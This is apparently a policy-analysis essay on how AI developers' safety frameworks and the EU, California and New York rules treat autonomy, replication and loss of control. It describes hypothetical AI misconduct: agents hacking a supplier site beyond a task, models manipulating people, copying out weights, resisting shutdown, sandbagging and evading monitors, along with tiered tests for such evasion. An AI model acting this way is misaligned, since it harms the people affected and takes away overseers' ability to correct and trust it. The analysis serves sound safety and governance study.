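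Google's reasoning about cyberattacks suggests one reason an autonomy level seemed more urgent for cyber than for CBRN in 2024. The cyber level addressed the risk of modest attacks becoming numerous. In biology, a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could be a catastrophe, so it matters less how many attacks one person can run at once. A developer worried about biology would naturally begin with the chance that anyone succeeds at all, which is what uplift measures. An autonomy level could still be useful for CBRN, because a model that could do the work alone would also raise the chance of success.

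A more obvious explanation is that CBRN weapons require physical work, while a cyberattack can take place entirely in software. Someone has to obtain the materials, handle them and deliver the weapon. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because planning alone cannot supply enriched uranium. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives it some support in biology, since few novices finished even with a model's help.

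Automated laboratories weaken part of this argument. Some companies rent out robotic laboratories to customers who send instructions over the internet, and researchers have begun to let language models write those instructions. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots. The resulting system, Coscientist, planned and ran chemical reactions, although people still carried sample plates between machines. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment. GPT-5 designed successive rounds of tests for a robotic laboratory and found cheaper ways to make a protein, though people still prepared and loaded the materials.

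These ordinary experiments, run in well-equipped laboratories with willing operators, show that a model can direct bench work, but not that it could complete a weapons project. The Shanghai laboratory divides such a project into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. Robots could do much of the building, and the Shanghai laboratory lists cloud laboratories among the ways a model might help with acquisition. But robots would help little with release, and the company that owns them can check its customers and refuse suspicious orders. For now, the need for physical work is a fair reason to expect autonomous CBRN attacks later than autonomous cyberattacks. But the equipment is improving, so that need is a weak reason never to write a threshold for autonomous CBRN attacks.

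Another possible reason is that a model would reach the uplift threshold first, so an autonomy level would add nothing. This argument has considerable merit, because anyone who can instruct a model that can do the whole job can get the job done. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of producing a chemical or biological agent with baseline tools, and a model connected to a laboratory has a 30% chance. The novice's uplift from commanding the model is 29 percentage points. Such a model would exceed any sensible uplift threshold, and a less capable predecessor that could only give advice would probably have exceeded it already.

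An uplift threshold covers autonomous work in principle, but an uplift study can measure that work only if testers give the model the equipment to do it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants did all the bench work by hand. A model that was excellent at running laboratory robots would have gained no advantage from that skill, and the trial could have found little uplift from it.

The safeguards may also be too weak for the more capable model. Google's security recommendation for its CBRN level assumes thieves with limited resources, but a model that could run most of a weapons project might attract much more capable thieves, including states. A second CBRN level could call for stronger security, as Google's automation level for AI research does. It could also require safeguards during development, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology does.

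Autonomous cyberattacks are comparatively easy to test, because researchers can build a network in software, let a model attack it and reset everything for the next run. In biology, a run may take weeks and use up real materials. There is also no standard test for comparing results between developers, which is the problem the Shanghai laboratory cites.

Safety is a related concern, but the laboratory does not give it as a reason. A fully realistic test would have a model make a dangerous agent, which no responsible tester would allow. Testers could use harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did with human novices, but would have to judge how well the results apply to dangerous agents. Software tests can also be unsafe, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

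The lack of benchmarks is a good reason to leave autonomous biology out of a report that compares 18 models on standard tests, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a company's framework. Developers can write a threshold before they have a perfect test for it, as OpenAI has done. The Shanghai laboratory itself accepts imperfect measures for uplift, using automated question sets while acknowledging that studies with human participants would be more direct. If nobody includes a risk until benchmarks exist, developers also have less reason to fund the benchmarks.

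### Who intends the harm and who carries it out

Much of the confusion about autonomy within these domains comes from combining two questions, namely who intends the harm and who does the work. The answer to each can be a person or a model, which gives four combinations:

| | A person carries it out | A model carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends it** | A novice follows a model's advice on making a weapon | An agent attacks a company because its user ordered it to |
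| **A model intends it** | A model gets people to do something harmful for it | An agent attacks a company while pursuing a harmless task |

The bottom row uses "intends" loosely, to mean only that the harmful step came from the model and that no person asked for it. Harm need not be the model's goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to retrieve a missing invoice from a supplier's website. The login fails, so the agent finds a flaw in the site, breaks in and downloads the supplier's whole customer database to search for the invoice. The agent chose to attack the site, so this case belongs in the same cell as the Hugging Face break-in.

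Cyber uplift and cyber autonomy, as Google and the Shanghai laboratory originally described them, both belong in the top row and differ in who does the work. Google's first framework described even its separate autonomy domain, which covered replication, as concerning the "potential misuse" of autonomous models. The current version defines misuse as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. An uplift-only cyber domain can therefore still include an agent that attacks on command, but it excludes the agent in the invoice example.

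OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention" describes how the model works and does not specify who started it. An agent that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself meets the condition whether or not its user is malicious. This wording is useful because the two cases require much the same skills, so one capability test can provide evidence about both.

The same test can't measure how likely the second case is, because that depends on the model's propensity. The safeguards also differ. Checking the user's identity or training the model to refuse malicious requests wouldn't prevent the second case, because the accountant is honest and made an innocent request. Monitoring the agent's actions and restricting its network access could stop both attacks. Google requires its misuse safeguards only for external release, but an agent could make the invoice mistake just as easily while working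 for Google's own staff. Google would have to catch that case through its separate domain for AI research and misalignment.

Some cases are partly misuse and partly autonomy risk. A user might tell an agent to spy on a competitor, and the agent might decide to break into the competitor's bank as well. The user intended the spying but not the break-in. A safeguard against malicious users could still prevent both if it blocked the original request.

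None of the three standard cases belongs in the bottom-left cell, but other cases do. For example, a model that manages a warehouse might hire an electrician to disconnect a fire alarm that keeps interrupting deliveries, without telling him what the alarm is for. The electrician does the work without intending harm. Google has a level for harmful manipulation but classes it as misuse, so that level would not cover a model that manipulated people without anyone instructing it to.

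In biology, the bottom row would mostly contain accidents. For example, an agent in an automated laboratory might try to improve a harmless virus for use in vaccines and unknowingly make it more dangerous. In 2024, Google justified its level for experts partly by the chance of a very severe biological "attack or accident". Its later CBRN levels do not mention accidents, and since version 3.0 its framework has defined misuse as requiring a threat actor. An outbreak caused by such an accident would therefore fall outside the misuse domain, even if it killed as many people as a deliberate attack.

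## Reasons given for leaving autonomy out

Developers who leave the risk of a self-replicating or uncontrollable model out of their frameworks, or study it without setting a threshold, do so because it doesn't meet their criteria for inclusion. They rarely claim that such a model would be harmless. OpenAI and Meta have both published their criteria, so outsiders can check which ones autonomy doesn't meet and whether the criteria are sound.

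### The tests for entry

Meta (2025) listed four tests in its first framework. OpenAI adopted five about two months later, crediting Meta's as a partial source. In both frameworks, a risk has to pass every test.

| Test | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The same, plus at least one threat scenario along the path that Meta can simulate |
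| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm | No separate test |
| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The effects are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, or at that cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI | Nobody could do so with existing tools |
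| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it | The same |

Meta's requirement that it be able to simulate a threat scenario serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. Both depend on what the company knows how to do, while the other criteria depend on the danger itself. A company can therefore leave a risk out of its framework because the risk is small or because nobody knows how to test for it, and readers can't tell which unless the company explains.

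OpenAI puts a capability in a research category either because it needs more research before it can measure the capability rigorously, or because the capability causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. It gives the first kind of reason for replication and long-range autonomy, saying the threat models for these capabilities are "not yet sufficiently mature".

### Autonomous replication, test by test

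OpenAI has not publicly said whether replication passes each test, but readers can work this out from its definitions.

**Plausible.** A model could cause severe harm by earning money, renting servers and multiplying until its copies together commit enough crime. The last step is the weak one. Read literally, OpenAI's definition covers only copies that do their damage without using tracked capabilities, which rules out advanced hacking and biological weapons. If each copy instead took $20,000 from its victims through fraud, it would take ten million copies to do $200 billion of damage. A population that started with one copy and grew by 10% a day would reach that size in about 24 weeks. A convincing threat model would need a reason why banks, hosting companies and the police failed to stop it in that time. Because this one lacks such a reason, "not yet sufficiently mature" seems a fair description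 of it.

**Measurable.** Replication fails this criterion most clearly. The AI Security Institute's tests show whether a model can obtain computing power or install a copy of itself, but they provide little evidence about whether millions of copies could survive efforts to remove them. Biology has a similar problem. Novices with AI help did far better on written problems than on laboratory work, so written tests don't track the potential for harm very closely either. OpenAI still treats biology as measurable, and it has not said how closely tests must track potential harm to meet the criterion.

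**Severe.** Replication passes by definition, because OpenAI wrote severe harm into its description of the capability.

Replication also passes the "net new" test. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but they can't do paid work to pay for servers or make a new plan when a hosting company deletes them.

Replication probably meets OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because the wording concerns the severe harm, and the deaths replication could lead to would be irremediable whatever caused them. The spread alone might not meet it, since it would take weeks and defenders could reverse it if they removed copies faster than new ones appeared.

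In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out a complication, using the example of persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework altogether. People could in theory undo the effects of a highly persuasive model, but the model might have persuaded them not to try. A model that resists shutdown raises the same difficulty, since a remedy that works in theory may fail when the model acts to prevent it.

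OpenAI does track self-improvement, even though it describes the final harm only vaguely. It defines the risk as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The main difference seems to be that OpenAI can watch its own research speed up but has no comparable way to watch copies of a model spread.

### Nuclear weapons fail as well

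OpenAI's criteria also kept nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked categories, although the harm from a nuclear explosion is not speculative. OpenAI explains that basic facts about weapon design are public, but building a working weapon takes extensive classified expertise. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

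Meta also sets no thresholds for either risk, mainly because it considers obtaining materials a much greater barrier to nuclear weapons than obtaining expert information. On that view, a model that supplied only information would add little risk.

These decisions are good evidence that the companies did not design their tests to exclude autonomy, because the tests also excluded nuclear weapons, a textbook case of misuse with a human attacker and an obvious catastrophe. But the reasons for the two exclusions differ. Governments already hold the missing knowledge about nuclear weapons, so OpenAI can ask them for help, while somebody still has to do the research on replication. Governments also guard fissile material whatever AI companies do, and nothing comparable exists for finding self-running models on rented servers.

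OpenAI also plans different responses to nuclear and replication risks. If a model could meaningfully help someone obtain a nuclear weapon, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. The only response it lists for replication is to start tracking the risk.

Mowshowitz accepts the change for nuclear and radiological weapons as sensible prioritisation because he considers biology by far the biggest CBRN threat, but he rejects it for autonomy. These positions are consistent, since models were quickly getting better at autonomous work while fissile material was not getting easier to obtain.

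### Is autonomy only a means?

One argument for leaving autonomy out goes as follows:

1. A framework should set thresholds for abilities that lead to severe harm.
2. Working unaided or making copies harms nobody. Only what the model then does can cause harm.
3. The thresholds should therefore cover harmful acts, such as cyberattacks, and not autonomy.

Meta gave a similar reason in 2025, when it warned against "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". It did not want to hold back models that could bring large benefits and posed no catastrophic risk.

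The problem with the second premise is that it is true of almost every ability in a framework. OpenAI tracks both knowledge of how to grow a virus and the ability to speed up AI research, even though that knowledge harms nobody until someone uses it and faster research kills no one directly.

A defender of leaving autonomy out could reply that growing viruses is only a few steps from a weapon, while autonomy is useful for almost everything. This argument is strong for the ability to complete long tasks, because a threshold for it would catch every model that could move a company's payroll overnight, and the safeguards would fall mostly on harmless work. The argument is much weaker for replication, because few customers need a model that pays its own server bills and resists being switched off. Replication can also defeat the safeguards on other abilities, since a developer can't filter, monitor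 or withdraw copies running on somebody else's machines.

### Scenarios that nobody can simulate

A better argument for leaving autonomy out is that a threshold must be testable. A threshold commits a company to action such as delaying a release or halting development, so the company needs a test that can show when a model has crossed it, and that test requires a concrete scenario. If nobody can describe one for autonomy, the company would have to guess whether a model had crossed the threshold, and it could guess in its own favour as easily as against it. The Frontier Model Forum warns developers against becoming "overly speculative" when they have little evidence about how harm would occur.

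Mowshowitz calls the general approach "doomed", describing it as "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", and thinks it especially unsuitable for autonomous replication. The worry is that a very capable model could find a route its developers had missed, much as a grandmaster will reliably beat a weak chess player with moves that player could not have predicted.

He also objects that OpenAI removed "unknown unknowns", which its 2023 framework had treated as a separate risk category. The company now has to revise the framework when it discovers a new danger, and by then the danger may have arrived.

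*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published the essay as its authors' view, not the institute's. The essay compares developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield. A sensible plan would avoid the mines that the walkers can detect, improve their detectors, and allow for mines that they can't yet detect. Most frameworks attempt the first, some start on the second, and almost none attempt the third.

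The best example Collman and colleagues give is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. They reply that good evidence of a low risk would justify an omission, but a lack of understanding does not. The same objection applies to OpenAI's measurability test, which was not in the 2023 framework they reviewed.

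Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has identified, and to publish the numbers. To the objection that these numbers would be guesses, they answer that outsiders could at least see a published guess and criticise it. That is true, but a number for wholly unknown dangers would have so little evidence behind it that a company could choose almost any figure it liked, which would make it a poor basis for deciding whether to halt a training run.

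A developer could prepare for unexpected failures without such a number. Collman and colleagues point out that nuclear plants have enough backup systems to recover from many failures that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's monitoring of highly capable models during training is a modest step toward such preparation, because it applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The monitoring is at least a partial answer to Mowshowitz, though it came from a change in OpenAI's practice after the Hugging Face break-in, not from its entry tests.

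The companies also apply the demand for measurement unevenly. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, Meta admitted that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, and it relied on experts and senior managers to judge whether the uplift was significant. A company that accepts judgment for uplift could accept it for replication too. OpenAI had a written threshold for replication in 2023, rating a model Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Testers might have disagreed about whether a model met that threshold, but they would have had a written criterion to apply.

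### Weak models

Another argument is that autonomy thresholds can wait because current models are too weak to support themselves or escape control. Meta came close to saying this in 2025, when it distinguished urgent risks from theoretical ones that the technology it was building might not plausibly present.

But in other domains, neither company waits for models to become dangerous before including a risk in its framework, and much of the point of a framework is to set thresholds before models reach them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but it tracked both anyway. Meta likewise said that the catastrophic outcomes in its framework did not reflect what its models could do at the time.

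A more practical version of the argument is that testers learn little from models that fail every task. In 2023, METR's agents could not complete any of the harder replication tasks. Nobody could tell at that point which partial success would be the first sign of danger, so any threshold would have been partly arbitrary.

Events have since weakened both versions. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity because, with suitable tools and access, it could find and attack new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems "without a person guiding each step". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI thinks developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet.

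Neither Astra's rating nor the break-in shows that a model could survive on its own for months. Paying for servers and avoiding removal require different skills from breaking into a company. Still, a developer can no longer assume its models are weak and would have to demonstrate it with tests.

### The most urgent outcomes first

Meta made the argument from limited resources most openly in 2025. It said its framework would concentrate on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, which it called "the most urgent catastrophic outcomes", instead of spreading effort across many theoretical risks. The argument holds only if staff and time are limited, Meta has ranked the risks correctly, and work on lower-ranked risks would weaken protection against the top ones.

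The first assumption is true, and a company that tries to test for everything may do each test poorly. But the argument only supports giving autonomy less attention than biology, not leaving it out. A company with twenty evaluators could assign two to autonomy and the other eighteen to everything else. Meta's framework also gave no likelihood estimates to support its ranking. Collman and colleagues object to the general practice of listing individual risks without estimating the total, which leaves readers unable to tell how much of the risk was left out.

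Urgency also depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose a company expects to need biology tests in one year and autonomy tests in three. If the biology tests take six months to write and the autonomy tests take three years, the company should start on the autonomy tests now, even though that danger is further off.

OpenAI's research categories are a reasonable compromise. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and to review the results periodically. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports these categories but raises the concern that models may undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice. The compromise's weakness is its lack of a deadline. A risk can remain under study for as long as OpenAI considers the research immature, while the models continue to improve.

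When Meta left out loss of control in 2025, it said it might add new outcomes later, and it added loss of control 14 months afterwards. This supports both sides, because the omission was temporary but the ranking used to justify it did not last long.

### Do other categories already catch it?

Autonomy may not need its own category because a dangerous autonomous model would reach the threshold for another category first. To cause a catastrophe, a model would probably have to hack, help make weapons or improve AI systems, and frameworks already cover these abilities. The safeguards for those abilities would then also protect against the autonomous model.

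OpenAI's framework offers considerable support for this view. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could get around the company's sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz agrees that cybersecurity still covers a model's ability to copy itself out past current security, which was part of the old autonomy category.

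Abilities also tend to improve together. A model that could run a business, rent servers and avoid removal for months would very likely be a good programmer, and probably a good hacker. This argument for leaving autonomy out is fairly strong for a general-purpose model like Astra.

The argument for leaving autonomy out is weaker for a model that sustains itself with ordinary skills. A small model that did odd jobs online and rented servers with the income would not reach any tracked threshold. One copy would do little harm, but the case for tracking replication depends on what many copies could do.

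The safeguards may also be the wrong ones. At the High level, OpenAI specifically requires tighter security and protection against misuse for biology. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI says several tracked capabilities could be dangerous in a misaligned model, but specifically requires misalignment safeguards for only one of them, cybersecurity. A model that crossed the biology threshold might therefore have strong filters against malicious users but much less protection against its own actions.

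OpenAI's practice has partly closed this gap. It now organises its protections by stage as well as by category. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after public release. If OpenAI applies these measures to all its most capable models, autonomy matters less as a separate category. But a practice described in an announcement is easier to drop than a threshold in a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had already weakened some written commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

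### Meta changes its answer

When Meta added loss of control in April 2026, it kept all four of its tests, including the requirement for a scenario it can simulate. It now applied them to the loss of its ability to evaluate or monitor a model, which it counted as an outcome in itself, so it no longer had to simulate a catastrophe.

Meta checks for these failures in two stages. It first gives the model fairly simple tasks. If the model passes any of these checkpoints, Meta moves on to more realistic ones:

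| Ability | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | Consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | Does research typical of a senior engineer at Meta, or substantially speeds up AI progress |
| Behaving differently in tests | Changes its performance on chosen benchmarks when the test is designed to elicit this | Recognises tests and adapts to them consistently without detection |
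| Escaping monitoring | Does a main task and a competing side task together with little loss of performance | Finds the monitors and gets around or disables them without detection |

In the monitoring test, for example, Meta might ask a model to repair a billing program while copying a file it is not supposed to touch. If the model repairs the program 90% of the time when that is its only task, and completes both tasks 85% of the time, it has kept most of its performance and would probably go on to the second stage, where it would also have to get past the monitors.

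Meta would count AI progress as substantially faster if models mastered new benchmarks within six months of their release, across several fields and for at least two recent benchmarks in each. This rule is clear, but the result depends on how hard the benchmarks are.

The second stage also covers propensity. Meta's example standards are a score of at least 40% on the honesty benchmark MASK and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. The results inform Meta's judgment but do not determine it. The standards look lenient for a company trying to rule out a catastrophe.

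This approach answers much of the measurability objection, because Meta has found parts of the problem that it can test today. But Meta assumes the remaining step, from a failed monitor to a catastrophe, without testing it. That assumption fits poorly with Meta's 2025 warning against seeing too much risk in a capability alone, since the ability to evade a monitor is also only a means to harm.

A model that is good at evading tests may also evade the test for evasion. Meta therefore allows a model to reach the second-stage standard if Meta "cannot rule out" that it can evade detection. Under this rule, a lack of good measurements counts against the model, whereas under OpenAI's entry tests it keeps a risk out of the tracked categories. Meta's rule is more cautious, which makes sense for an ability that would itself interfere with measurement.

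Meta has not extended this reasoning to replication. It lists replication among the ways it could lose the ability to contain a model, but sets no threshold because it considers current evaluations too immature. It treats the gradual erosion of human oversight, in which people come to depend on AI systems and lose the skills to check them, the same way. That risk might also fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, since it could develop over years and people could in principle reverse it for much of that time.

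Meta could approach replication the way it proposes to approach AI-controlled machines, such as drone swarms, which its framework also discusses as an emerging risk without a threshold. Meta suggests it could begin with a simple simulation in which a model has to fly a drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model failed, Meta could rule out the more dangerous abilities for the time being.

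Developers could test replication in a similar way, by having a model try to rent a server and keep a copy of itself running there for a week, inside an isolated network. Passing would not prove that the model could cause a catastrophe, so the test would not meet OpenAI's standard of closely tracking the harm. But a clear failure, after testers had tried hard to help the model succeed, would be good evidence that it could not yet replicate in the real world, and a pass would be a reason to investigate further.

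## Autonomy and loss of control in law and regulatory codes

A developer that leaves loss of control out of its voluntary framework may still have to account for it to regulators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all cover models that escape human control. They differ in how they separate misuse from autonomy, and they mostly let companies decide what level of capability is too high.

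### The European code of practice

The European Commission released the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected that part to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

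Signatories must assess at least four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines the first three by what a model enables. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't require an attacker.

The code lists replication and automated AI research as possible causes of loss of control, along with misalignment, deception and power-seeking. The general ability to work autonomously appears only in a longer list of "sources" that companies must consider when they look for risks. The code therefore treats autonomy as a means to harm, and requires companies to examine it for that reason. Some developers also treat autonomy as a means to harm, but they give this as a reason to leave it out.

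The CBRN category covers "attacks or accidents", so unlike Google's misuse domain it would probably include an accidental outbreak from an automated laboratory.

For each of the four risks, a company must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may use different criteria for other risks that tiers don't suit, but the code does not allow this for these four.

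Under OpenAI's entry tests, a risk that nobody can measure stays out of the tracked categories. A company that signs the code, however, has to find something about loss of control that it can measure, and it may choose whatever is easiest. For example, it might check only whether a model can underperform when told to, and learn little about the model's propensity to do so.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. It must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

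The company defines "acceptable" itself, so this constraint is weaker than it appears. However, the company has to justify its definition to the European AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework.

The European code also treats the model as a possible insider threat. Companies must run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that the models copy out their own weights. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model taking its own weights, the company must report it within five days of learning of that involvement. The main voluntary frameworks set no binding threshold for replication.

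Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. These seven are among the twelve developers with voluntary frameworks in METR's count. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. It must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate its compliance another way.

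### California's three kinds of catastrophe

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) preserves the text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

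- **Weapons:** given expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- **Unsupervised conduct:** carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- **Evasion:** evaded the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause is about uplift. "Expert-level" describes the help, so the recipient could be a novice or an expert. The law excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). The baseline is therefore what someone could find without such a model, so a company can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. The clause also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track.

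Cyberattacks appear only in the clause on unsupervised conduct, so the amount of human involvement matters a great deal. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a chain of hospitals and does $2 billion in damage. She could do this in three ways:

1. She tells an agent to attack the hospitals and goes to bed. The agent does the rest. This fits the clause, because the clause concerns supervision and does not ask who wanted the attack.
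2. She asks the model for advice and types every command herself. The model has not acted without supervision, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition.
3. The agent does the work, but she approves each step with a click. The answer depends on whether her approval is "meaningful", a word that the law does not define.

The damage is the same in each case. The argument for applying the evasion clause to the second case seems weak, because the criminal did the evading. A lawyer might still try, by arguing that a model that ignores its safety training has escaped its developer's control.

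In cybersecurity, California's definition includes autonomous attacks but appears to leave out uplift, which is almost the reverse of Google's uplift-only domain. The legislature may not have intended this, since the act's opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", which suggests a broader concern. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also summarises the operative clause narrowly, as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks".

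The single-incident requirement narrows the definition further. A campaign of many small automated attacks could do billions of dollars in damage and still not qualify, unless a court treated the campaign as one incident.

The evasion clause is California's closest equivalent to the European idea of loss of control. It does not require the model to commit a crime. A model that locked a chemical plant's operators out of the controls would meet it if the foreseeable result was a disaster of the required size.

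SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention replication or automated AI research. Either could fall under the definition only by leading to one of the three kinds of conduct it lists.

### What California requires

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and managing risks from internal use. One of the internal risks the law names is a model getting around oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months.

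The law does not specify where any threshold should be. A company could set its threshold for evasion so high that no model would reach it for decades, and seemingly still comply. The law prohibits materially false statements about the company's risks, but a high threshold is not one. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, promising less also reduces the company's legal risk.

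California requires companies to report four kinds of critical safety incident, normally within 15 days:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

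The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, so a company doesn't have to report every time a model fools its monitors in such a test.

Most of these definitions apply only after someone has been hurt. If a model secretly copied its weights to a rented server and injured nobody, California would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way described. The European code would require one if the copying amounted to a serious breach. No death or injury has come to light from the Hugging Face break-in, so the duty to report it under California's law would probably depend on whether OpenAI's models had deceived the company.

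### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the original definition of harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law therefore shares the apparent gap in California's law for cyberattacks that a person supervises.

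Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the two laws require identical frameworks. The lists of subjects do match, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. This gives regulators some basis for objecting to a vague framework, although they still cannot point to a threshold that the company should have used.

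The larger differences are in enforcement. New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident once it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Summaries on internal use are due quarterly unless the state agrees to another schedule, whereas California lets the company set its own. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but approval does not depend on what the model can do.

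The table applies the texts to several cases, assuming each could cause enough harm to qualify. The answers are interpretations, since no court appears to have tested the definitions.

| Case | European code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A person follows a model's advice and attacks a hospital network | Cyber offence | Probably not covered |
| An agent carries out the same attack alone, on a user's order | Cyber offence | Unsupervised conduct |
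| An agent breaks into a supplier's website to find an invoice | Arguably loss of control | Unsupervised conduct |
| A model copies itself out and resists removal | Loss of control | Evasion |
| A laboratory agent accidentally makes a virus more dangerous | CBRN accident | Probably not covered |
| Models improve their successors until nobody can direct them | Loss of control | Covered only if a model then does one of the three listed things |

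### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's response to these laws is a useful test of whether they change anything, because the company already had a detailed voluntary framework without a loss-of-control category. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and described it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. The document serves as OpenAI's legally required framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. (METR's list of voluntary policies includes a Microsoft framework with the same name, which is a different document.)

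The regulatory document has the same four categories as the European legal text. OpenAI's definition of loss of control starts with the European wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, then adds evasion and unsupervised crime from the Californian legal text.

OpenAI left cyberattacks out of this definition and put them in its cyber category, which covers both help to attackers and automated attacks. Its document therefore covers a criminal who types every command herself, but California's definition probably does not.

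Under OpenAI's combined definition, if a user orders an agent to extort money from a company and the agent does so unsupervised, this counts as a loss of control. But the example is misuse, because the agent did what the user asked and the user never lost control of it. Safeguards against it would include checking users and refusing such requests.

OpenAI also set a lower threshold for harm in the regulatory document, which covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is far higher. An agent that caused an industrial accident with 60 deaths could therefore fall under the regulatory document but not the Preparedness Framework.

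### The three tiers

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. Each combines how well a model works with how well it evades detection:

| Tier | Work | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at an expert's level | Deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably escapes detection by various kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
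| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Hides so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping human control |

OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include a model that subtly underperforms when told to, which existing models can already do. An example for Tier 2 is a model that plants flaws in software that expert reviewers miss. At Tier 3, a model might acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it. This is the closest example to autonomous replication, a term that does not appear in the tiers.

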